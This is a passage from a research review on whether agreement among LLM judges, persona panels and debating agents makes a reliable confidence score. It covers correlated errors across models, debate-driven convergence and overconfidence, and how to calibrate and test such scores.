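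Increasing the panel from two judges to 20 also raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10.1 points on all six sets with yes-or-no labels or preferences. Going from two to 11 reduced the error on five of the six scoring sets, but the error on research papers rose from 1.60 to 1.86 points on a ten-point scale. These gains are compatible with Kohli's results, where the number of effective votes rose from 1.45 with two judges to 2.18 with nine. The main comparisons were with other ways of combining votes, and they measured the accuracy of the final verdicts. They don't show whether a calibrated panel beats its best member, or whether agreement after the adjustment is a better confidence score.

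### Why different models make the same mistakes

Shared errors appear across many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too. Ding also found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than expected by chance.

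Even judges that work differently can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared the 84 most confident errors that one of them, Jev, made on graded scales with verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they usually give those answers. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same companies as the LLM judges also repeated most of the errors. A jury never significantly beat the best single judge.

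Disputed items account for some of the overlap. Human raters had split on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. But in Kohli's data, shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement cut the correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so most of the correlation came from something other than the difficulty that human disagreement captures. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for models.

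Sharing a developer or design makes models' errors modestly more alike. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors.

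More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. This pattern is well supported, but it doesn't identify a cause. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may increasingly be ones that mislead every model. Similar errors directly affect LLM judging, because judges tend to mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves. In the same study, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

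Shared surface preferences have the most direct experimental support, because VoirDire's edits to presentation change the scores, though that evidence comes from small models. Shared training text is a plausible cause of many errors but is harder to test, because most companies don't disclose what they train on. The Decider is a partial exception. Its published training code uses a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the data, which is one way errors can spread between companies. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that judges may read instructions too literally, not know the raters' unwritten conventions, or tend to avoid top grades, but say that their data can't separate these explanations.

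More votes from similar judges can't expose an error that all of them make. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore proposes estimating where the judges on a fact-checking panel are likely to miss the same false claims and, when that risk is high, using evidence to check any claim the panel has accepted.

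## Do personas turn one model into many voters?

In a persona panel, the user prompts one model in several roles and counts each answer as a separate vote. This is easier to set up than a panel of different models, but the votes give more information than repeated samples only if the roles change which mistakes the model makes.

### From five roles to a confidence score

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two drafts, A or B, explains a medicine better. It gives one model both drafts five times, assigning a different role each time, and each time asks for the probability that A is better.

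| Role | Probability that A is better | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.9 | A |
| Teacher | 0.8 | A |
| Retired patient | 0.7 | A |
| Lawyer | 0.6 | A |
| Nurse | 0.4 | B |

A simple vote gives draft A a confidence score of 0.80, because four of five roles chose it. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.68, since some of those votes were lukewarm. A weighted average lets some roles count for more. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, make each persona's weight proportional to

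1 + 0.5e + 0.5r

where e is the persona's expertise and r is how well it represents the intended users, both between 0 and 1. If the nurse scores 1 on both and the others score 0, the nurse's answer counts double and the result is 0.63. The same five answers have then produced three different scores, and only a test on labelled examples can show which is best calibrated.

### What a role changes in a model's output

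Personas affect what a model writes, but the choice of model affects it far more. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer 100 open-ended prompts with ranked lists under each of five invented personality profiles. They grouped the answers into concepts and used a simple classifier to predict where each set of lists came from.

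The classifier identified the correct model 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It identified the correct persona only 10.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the differences between models were much larger than those between personas. When it compared only lists from the same model, it identified the correct persona 32.3% of the time. This fell to 28.4% after the researchers removed concepts close to the wording of the profiles, so the personas did more than make the models repeat the profiles.

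Personas showed more clearly in the simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026). Five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters played characters built from the posts and biographies of real accounts on Moltbook, a network for AI agents. Word choice identified the model 92% of the time. It identified the persona 33% of the time, 14 times the chance rate.

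Personas also widen the range of opinions. In tests of seven models, *More Is Not More* (2026) found that the simplest persona descriptions brought most of the gain and that extra detail added less. With 20 personas split into four groups, 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in a group appeared in no other group. Adding more roles is therefore a better way to get variety than writing longer ones. But these three studies measured wording, concepts and opinions, and a model can word an answer differently and still make the same mistake.

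### Expert roles and accuracy

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how personas affect whether models answer correctly. It tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths, totaling 21,575 questions. The models answered with no persona, as experts in the subject, and as personas with irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color.

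Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. Its accuracy improved on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history, and never fell significantly. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many when it played a very narrow specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilization.

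Irrelevant details could do more damage. In the most extreme case, the worst name or color lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Roles can therefore change a model's errors, but some of the change is extra errors. A persona that makes the model less accurate may disagree with the others more often, which looks like independence, even though its vote is worse.

### How often personas share errors

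Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*. They wrote 31 personas: 18 "practitioners" with a way of analysing texts, such as a literary critic, and 13 lay people, such as a taxi driver. They had three open models answer 200 items as each persona, choosing which of two stories was more like a third. The last column of the table applies the formula for the effective number of votes to the measured correlations.

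| Model | Average persona right | Best persona right | Vote of 31 right | Error correlation: practitioners / lay | Effective votes: 18 practitioners / 13 lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1% | 71.7% | 74.3% | 0.37 / 0.41 | 2.5 / 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0.52 / 0.62 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 0.21 / 0.24 | 3.9 / 3.4 |

The vote beat every individual persona except the high-school student on Gemma, which matched it. Pooling all 93 combinations of persona and model raised accuracy to 75.8%, only 1.3 points above the Gemma panel alone. On a separate test set of 400 items, the pooled vote was right 70.3% of the time.

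Some of these correlations are no higher than the 0.33 to 0.44 that Kohli found between different models, but this doesn't necessarily make personas nearly as good as separate models, because random variation between runs also lowers the correlation. At a correlation of about 0.4, two Qwen personas give the same answer roughly 73% to 75% of the time. Upravitelev and colleagues also ran each persona ten times and kept its majority answer. The agreement they report for those answers implies that two personas matched at least 86% of the time. Much of the apparent variety was therefore chance. The study doesn't compare personas with repeated sampling without roles, which would also produce this chance variation.

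The paper's best predictor of accuracy was also a form of self-consistency, namely how often personas repeated their own answers over ten runs. Across items, this measure had a correlation with accuracy of 0.37 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with only about 0.10 for verbalized confidence.

The errors overlapped more in a newer model. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, each checking whether a text supported a claim. Over 1,950 examples, the error correlations were 0.52 between skeptic and advocate, 0.65 between skeptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. By the same formula, the three roles amount to about 1.3 independent votes. The roles read each other's arguments before giving their final verdicts, which may have made their errors more alike.

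Ji also tested whether better-written roles would help, using seven rewritten sets of role prompts on 120 new examples. The best set raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but with seven versions tried, that gain could be chance. No other rewritten set got an example right that the best set got wrong, so a vote among the seven could not have beaten it. The panel was wrong on 49 of the 120 examples under every version, including the original.

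### Personas against other uses of the same calls

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison closest to a fair test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 7,000 screenshots of AI-generated web pages and apps on a five-point scale. Five people had rated each screenshot, and their average rating was the standard. Some personas had only a description, and others also had a record of their earlier answers to questions relevant to the ratings.

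| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas, description only | 0.811 | 0.196 |
| Five personas with earlier answers | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| The same, with discussion and weights | 0.922 | 0.110 |

The three middle methods all use five ratings per screenshot. Ratings from described personas correlated with people's ratings only slightly better than those from reworded prompts did, though their average error was clearly smaller. Most of the remaining gain came from the record of earlier answers. Wu and colleagues measured how well the pooled rating matches human taste, but did not test whether disagreement among the personas shows which ratings are wrong.

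Related experiments have had mixed results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 prompts, each checking a proof in a different way, with 12 repeats of the best single prompt. The varied prompts were more accurate and gave steadier verdicts for the same number of calls, but they were checking strategies, not personas. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter its own reasoning strategy on competition maths and did not find the expected gain over plain repeated attempts. The results may differ because a proof has several distinct things to check, whereas every solver of a maths problem faces the same hard step.

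*Persona Switch* (2026) did compare roles with random sampling. Its method combines ordinary and role-play output as the model writes, and it performed worse on two reasoning tasks when sampling replaced the role-play. However, the method produces a single answer, so it has no agreement score. None of these studies tests whether agreement among personas separates right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among the same number of plain samples. Until someone runs that test, there is no good reason to trust agreement among four of five personas more than agreement among four of five repeated samples.

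### Unanimous experts who were separate models

A different kind of "expert" panel gave one encouraging result. *MOSAIC* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks three experts for each question and, if they agree, skips a final step that needs more compute. On 2,100 questions from MMLU-Pro, the three were unanimous 960 times and right in 82.9% of those cases. The full system was right on 63.2% of all questions, which implies about 47% on those where the experts disagreed. Used as a yes-or-no confidence score, unanimity has an AUROC of about 0.69.

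These experts came from a pool of six separate models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and were not personas. A router chose among the models by skill and could choose the same one more than once for a question. On GPQA, a single model filled 429 of 594 places, an average of more than two of the three per question, so some of the agreement there was between answers from the same model. Mitra and colleagues suggest that agreement among such experts may be stronger evidence than agreement among samples from one model, but they did not compare the two.

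### Simulated annotators and a guaranteed rate of agreement

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, build the voters from examples of human choices. Their LLM judge picks the better of two texts. To simulate one human annotator, the prompt shows the judge up to five choices that person made earlier and asks it to predict the person's next choice. The researchers repeat this for up to five annotators and average the probabilities:

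c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Here x is the pair of texts, y is a possible verdict and N is the number of simulated annotators. The score c is high when the simulated annotators give the same verdict, each with high confidence.

The table shows how well several scores predicted whether GPT-4 Turbo would match the human majority on chat replies (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR).

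| Confidence score | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators, real choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

In the third row, the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval remained, so it came largely from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. On TL;DR, the real choices accounted for nearly all of the gain in AUROC. With the small model Mistral 7B, five simulated annotators ranked verdicts better than semantic entropy over 20 reasoned samples on AlpacaEval (0.632 against 0.572), but the two were nearly equal on TL;DR (0.654 against 0.650).

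The guarantee comes from a separate step. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α, such as 10%, and a chance of failure δ, also 10% in the experiments. The software then takes a few hundred items with human labels and tries thresholds from the strictest downward. At each threshold λ, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items it keeps, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. If the judge disagrees on 5 of 100 kept items, the limit is 9.1% and the threshold passes. With 6 of 100 it fails, because the limit is above 10%. The software stops at the last threshold before the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, that threshold satisfies

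P(verdict matches the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds only if the labelled items are a random sample from the same source as the items the judge will see later. It applies to the average over all kept items, so the judge could still do much worse on a particular kind of item. Where each item has only one human label, the guarantee covers agreement with that label rather than with a majority. It doesn't determine how many items the judge will keep. Almost any confidence score could carry the same guarantee, since the software would just withhold more verdicts if the score were poor.

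Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, passing items from cheap judges to GPT-4 Turbo when the cheap judges' confidence was low. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, the system accepted verdicts on 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a token probability of at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of items but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

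They also tried a case the proof doesn't cover, in which the texts to be judged came from different chatbots than the labelled ones. The system still met each target in more than 90% of splits, but at a target of 90% agreement it kept only 31.8% of the items.

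## Does debate before the vote make confidence more accurate?

In multi-agent debate, copies of one model, or different models, read one another's answers and reasoning before they vote. Debate sometimes makes the final answer more accurate, but it tends to make the vote a worse confidence score, because the models converge whether or not they are right.

### How a debate produces its vote

Each participant, or agent, first answers alone. The software then sends each agent the question again, along with every agent's last reply, and asks for a revised answer. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, a majority vote decides the final answer. In other versions, the agents answer in turn, each agent sees only some of the other replies, or a separate model picks the final answer.

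Suppose three of five agents first choose B, and the other two switch to B after reading the replies of the first three. Agreement rises from 60% to 100%, but the last two votes depend on the first three, so the new score may be hardly better evidence than the original. If all five had chosen B separately, none would have copied another, though they might still share errors.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven LLM judges from different companies debate whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 items with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% before the debate to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but after the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. The share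 of judges who backed a verdict then predicted its correctness slightly worse than chance (AUROC just under 0.5), because the only remaining dissent was over correct verdicts. The 291 items were easier than average, because disputed items were more often excluded for unreadable replies.

The judges' arguments explained little of the convergence. Showing judges only their peers' verdicts, without reasons, reproduced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity, and asking them to reconsider without seeing their peers' responses reproduced 79.6%. A tester who wants to use the vote as a confidence score should record it before the judges reconsider.

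*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a small open model with the same number of rounds of solo reflection. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The third model's gain was smaller and could be chance. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reflection. Over twelve rounds, the three debating copies came close to counting as a single independent vote, while copies that reflected alone stayed more independent.

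The researchers also had agents answer after reading their peers' responses but before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer in the debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% under solo reflection. The reasoning an agent writes after switching is therefore weak evidence that it checked its peers' arguments.

Describing how the agents relate to one another can affect the vote. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the agents were described as having more positive relations, more of the initially disputed questions ended in unanimous wrong answers. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a system that acted whenever its agents reached consensus was wrong up to 32.1% of the time.

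### Rising confidence on both sides

Stated confidence can also rise during a debate without good reason. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. They then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

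| Opponent | Confidence after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| An identical model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| An identical model, odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| An identical model, confidence made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

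Exactly one side wins, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If one side has an 83% chance, the other has a 17% chance. When models debated different models, the chances they gave at the end added up to about 167% on average.

The arguments also can't justify the rise in average confidence from 64.1% to 75.2% against an identical opponent. A strong speech raises one side's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average over both sides should stay at 50% throughout the debate, even if one side of the motion is easier to argue. Each model saw its own latest speech before its opponent's, but it had no reason to expect a copy of itself to argue worse.

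Confidence rose less, by about three points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), when the prompt asked the models to consider why they would win and why their opponent might win. This fits the finding by Koriat and colleagues that considering reasons against an answer improves people's calibration, but the models' initial confidence was still far above 50%.

The AI jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, so the experiment has no reliable record of who won. It therefore shows overconfidence but not whether the more confident side tended to be right. The models were also told to argue for a side, whereas agents answering a factual question usually are not.

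In tests with an answer key, debate had mixed effects on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Ji's three-role debates, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, which is still weak. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with correctness. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers when agents debated than when they corrected themselves alone. In its most extreme case, a Ministral model stated 98.1% confidence on average and was right 14.4% of the time.

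### Does the gain come from the debate or the vote?

A debate combines discussion with a vote, and the vote alone can raise accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates their effects by comparing debates among five copies of a model with a vote on five answers given without debate. The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
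| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead came from one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still led without the arithmetic set, 69.7% to 67.2%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate and a plain vote scored within about one point of each other on all four sets. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also found that five debate methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods on nine benchmarks.

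Some of debate's earlier gains over the vote may have come from faulty marking. On the GSM8K maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when an older program extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues required a fixed answer format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

Their theoretical argument treats each agent as holding a tally for every possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the tally, then adds one for each answer it sees, including its own. If A is the total tally, p the share for the right answer and n the number of answers seen, the expected number of right answers is np. The expected share after the round is therefore

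E[new p] = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

Suppose each of five agents starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so p is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the tallies to 6 and 4 and leaves the right answer's share at 0.6. In a particular debate, the share rises if four or five agents are right and falls if most are wrong, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

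In this model, the average agent is then no more accurate after debate. A vote on separate answers can still be more accurate than the average agent, but debate slightly reduces that benefit. In this example, a vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, because the agents' tallies now share the same chance results.

The result assumes that the agents are identical and all see one another's answers. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, so a sound argument for the right answer moves an agent no more than a bad argument for a wrong one, and that no agent finds its own mistake by reworking the problem.

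The data fit these assumptions only in part, and accuracy sometimes fell during debate. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen's agents changed by about one point or less on four of seven sets. It fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, and by four to five points on arithmetic and GSM8K. The first exchange may have lowered accuracy more. On the arithmetic problems, single Qwen answers were right 81.4% of the time, compared with only 54.0% for agents in round one.

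Choi and colleagues also tested debates in which the software used the answer key to lock in every right answer. Average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. They then tried a method that doesn't need an answer key, in which agents had to keep or adopt the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of two-round debates to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

### When agents correct a wrong majority

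Debate did much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, several characters make statements, and the agents must work out who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time.

| Characters in the puzzle | Vote right before debate | Vote right after debate | Average agent right before | Average agent right after |
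|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

Before the debate, the vote was less accurate than the average agent, probably because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. In this setting, discussion could spread a good solution that a vote would have discarded. The comparison has no control group in which agents worked through each character alone for the same number of steps, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning.

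Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority they belonged to. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Agents that started in a right majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Corrections of wrong majorities had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy.

Accuracy was also higher when the agents started without a clear majority, after controlling for puzzle size and initial accuracy. Showing the agents one another's stated confidence had no significant effect.

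### Calibrated confidence and varied starting answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, respond to the martingale argument by changing two of its conditions. First, they draw ten answers and start the debate with five of them, selected to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of starting with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. Second, they train the agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches how often they are right, and to use the other agents' confidence when revising their answers.

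In the tally example, suppose three of five answers are right, and each right answer adds 0.8 to its tally while each wrong one adds 0.6. The tallies rise from 3 and 2 to 5.4 and 3.2, and the share for the right answer rises from 60% to 63%. If the two amounts are swapped, so that the wrong answers are more confident, the share falls to 57%. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected correctness rises if higher confidence goes with being right, so the method depends on a confidence score that already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

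Their results, averaged here over six question sets, favor both changes:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The gains over the vote are modest, and the new methods have an advantage in the comparison because they use more samples or extra training. Agents that started from varied answers and were trained only to be right, without the confidence reward, reached 74.0% and 70.0%. Because the starting answers are deliberately varied, agreement among the five no longer measures self-consistency. The main results report accuracy, not how well calibrated the final confidence was.

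Lin and Hooi (2025) measured both in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. Their system, ConfMAD, attaches a confidence score to each agent's answer and takes the more confident agent's answer as final. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini debating Microsoft's Phi-4, with token probability as the confidence score. The calibrated version uses Platt scaling. BIGGSM and MATH contain maths problems, and BBH tests varied kinds of reasoning.

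| Question set | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with raw confidence | Debate with calibrated confidence | ECE, raw | ECE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 0.315 | 0.068 |
| BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 0.182 | 0.010 |
| MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 0.217 | 0.025 |

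Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the final choice, because with two agents and no confidence scores, the system broke ties at random. But the agents also improved. On MMLU, calibrated confidence raised GPT-4o mini's final accuracy from 80.6% to 83.3% and Phi-4's from 80.4% to 82.7%.

Platt scaling improved the calibration, while debate alone changed it little. On MMLU, the raw scores before debate had a calibration error of 0.194 for GPT-4o mini and 0.153 for Phi-4, measured on a separate set of questions. After debate, the raw scores of the final answers had an error of 0.182.

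Lin and Hooi also looked at cases where the two agents disagreed and only one was right, and counted how often the right agent was more confident. On MMLU, using raw confidence, it was more confident in 60.8% of these cases before the debate, but in only 27.3% of those left after one round. With calibrated confidence, the figures were 66.8% and 57.5%. The remaining disagreements were probably harder, but a user who chose between them by raw confidence after that round would usually have picked the wrong answer.

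## How should such a score be tested before it is used?

A user can use a confidence score to rank answers and check the doubtful ones first, to withhold answers that score too low, or to trigger a second attempt, such as a fresh sample or a call to a larger model. A score that works for one of these uses may fail at another, so a tester has to decide what the score is for before measuring anything.

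### When a second attempt pays

The prompt-rewording score that Sethi tested on Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.990, but using it to replace actions corrected no failed tasks. The model carried out household tasks in a text simulation, one action at a time. Before each action, the software queried the model again with three rewordings of the prompt. If at most one rewording led to the same action, the software replaced the original action with a new random sample. The model completed the same 11 of 30 tasks with and without this check, but the check raised the average number of calls per task from 5.9 to 26.9. In a separate run of 90 attempts, it used 4.32 times as many calls and again changed no outcome.

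Sethi gives a rule for when second attempts are worthwhile. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the share of those that the second attempt repairs, and h the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. A second attempt pays only if

e·r − (1 − e)·h > cost of the attempt

where the cost is a fraction of what a right answer is worth.

Suppose the software flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The second attempts correct 18 of the 60 wrong answers (r = 0.3) and spoil 4 of the 40 right ones (h = 0.1). The net gain is 14 right answers, or 0.14 per attempt. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the attempts are worthwhile as long as each costs less than 14 cents. With a worse score, only 20 of the 100 flagged answers might be wrong. At the same rates, the second attempts would then correct 6 answers and spoil 8, a net loss of 2 right answers even if the attempts were free.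 Even a score that flags only wrong answers is useless for this purpose if the second attempts never correct any.

If the second attempt is a challenge to every answer, r is the correction rate c and h is the cave rate k. With cost set to zero, Sethi's rule becomes the break-even rule for asking "Are you sure?".

### What a small test can't show

If a method only replaces wrong answers, it can improve at most as many results as the model first got wrong. To compare results with and without the method on the same questions, a tester looks at the questions where the outcome changed. If the method has no effect, each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The probability that five changes all go in the same direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, and for six changes it is 3%. A test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least six changes, so it cannot detect an improvement from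 such a method if the model first got fewer than six questions wrong.

In Sethi's larger experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got only 4 of 60 grade-school maths problems wrong. Repairing all four would have given a p-value of 12.5%, so even a perfect method could not have passed the significance test. If a method truly improved the results on 5% of tasks, a 60-task test would detect the improvement only 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. The problem gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer errors on familiar benchmarks.

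The experiment also shows why a tester should record how often a score leads to any action. Three of the methods could replace an answer when the confidence score was low, but they never did so on the 60 maths problems, so their maths results don't show whether replacement helps. Across all six methods tested, the only improvement in maths was on a single problem, which the model answered differently even when given identical requests at temperature zero. On household tasks, the same three methods replaced between 1.3% and 4.3% of actions and rescued three tasks. Plain repeated sampling with a vote rescued those three and two others.

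Rankings are also unreliable when the test includes only a few errors. On the 60 maths answers, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.75, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 1. All but two answers had full agreement, so the result depended on those two.

Withholding answers raises a different difficulty, because agreement scores often tie. In one of Sethi's runs, the 30 highest-scoring answers out of 50 were all right, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight answers with the same score. Depending on which of the eight the software kept, accuracy could be anywhere from 96.7% to 100%. Even a perfect record on 30 answers is weak evidence of a low error rate. If n kept answers are all right, the true error rate could still (at 95% confidence) be as high as

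1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 9.5% for 30 answers. It takes 59 right answers in a row to bring the limit below 5%.

### Turning a raw score into a probability

A tester needs cases with known answers to turn a share of votes, or of challenges survived, into a probability. Platt scaling, the method that Sicilia and colleagues extended, uses such cases to fit a curve in which the log-odds of being right are αZ + β for a raw score Z. It chooses the α and β that make the labelled results most probable. If α = 4 and β = −2.4, an agreement of 0.6 becomes a probability of 50%, 0.8 becomes 69% and full agreement becomes 83%. If α is close to zero, every answer gets roughly the average accuracy, which suggests that the raw score contains little information. A single challenge splits the answers into only two groups, so the tester can skip the curve and count how many of the surviving answers were right,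 and how many of the dropped ones.

The fitted numbers apply only to the model and kind of task they were fitted on. In Ding's audit of GPQA questions, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a curve fitted to Sonnet would have greatly overstated GPT-4.1's reliability. Calibration can also fail when the questions change. Zollo and colleagues adjusted token probabilities using one set of maths problems, and on another set the adjusted probabilities were less well calibrated than the unadjusted ones.

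A panel needs labels for more than the curve, because the tester must also decide how to combine the votes. The most flexible way is a table with a separate probability for each pattern of votes. With seven judges and two possible verdicts there are 128 patterns, and each further judge doubles the number. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compute each entry in such a table as

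(cases where A was better + 0.5 × overall share) / (cases + 0.5)

counting only cases with that pattern. The overall share is how often A was better in all the labelled cases. If it is one half, and A was better in both of the two cases with a certain pattern, the entry is 0.90. Two cases are a thin basis for 90% confidence.

The researchers compared such tables with simpler methods, such as a weighted average with one weight per judge. They used seven judges, mostly small open models, on four sets of human judgments. The simpler methods had the lower average squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and in 11 of those the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The table did better on an artificial task where the right answer depended on one particular combination of six votes. Its error there fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the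 labels covered every pattern of votes.

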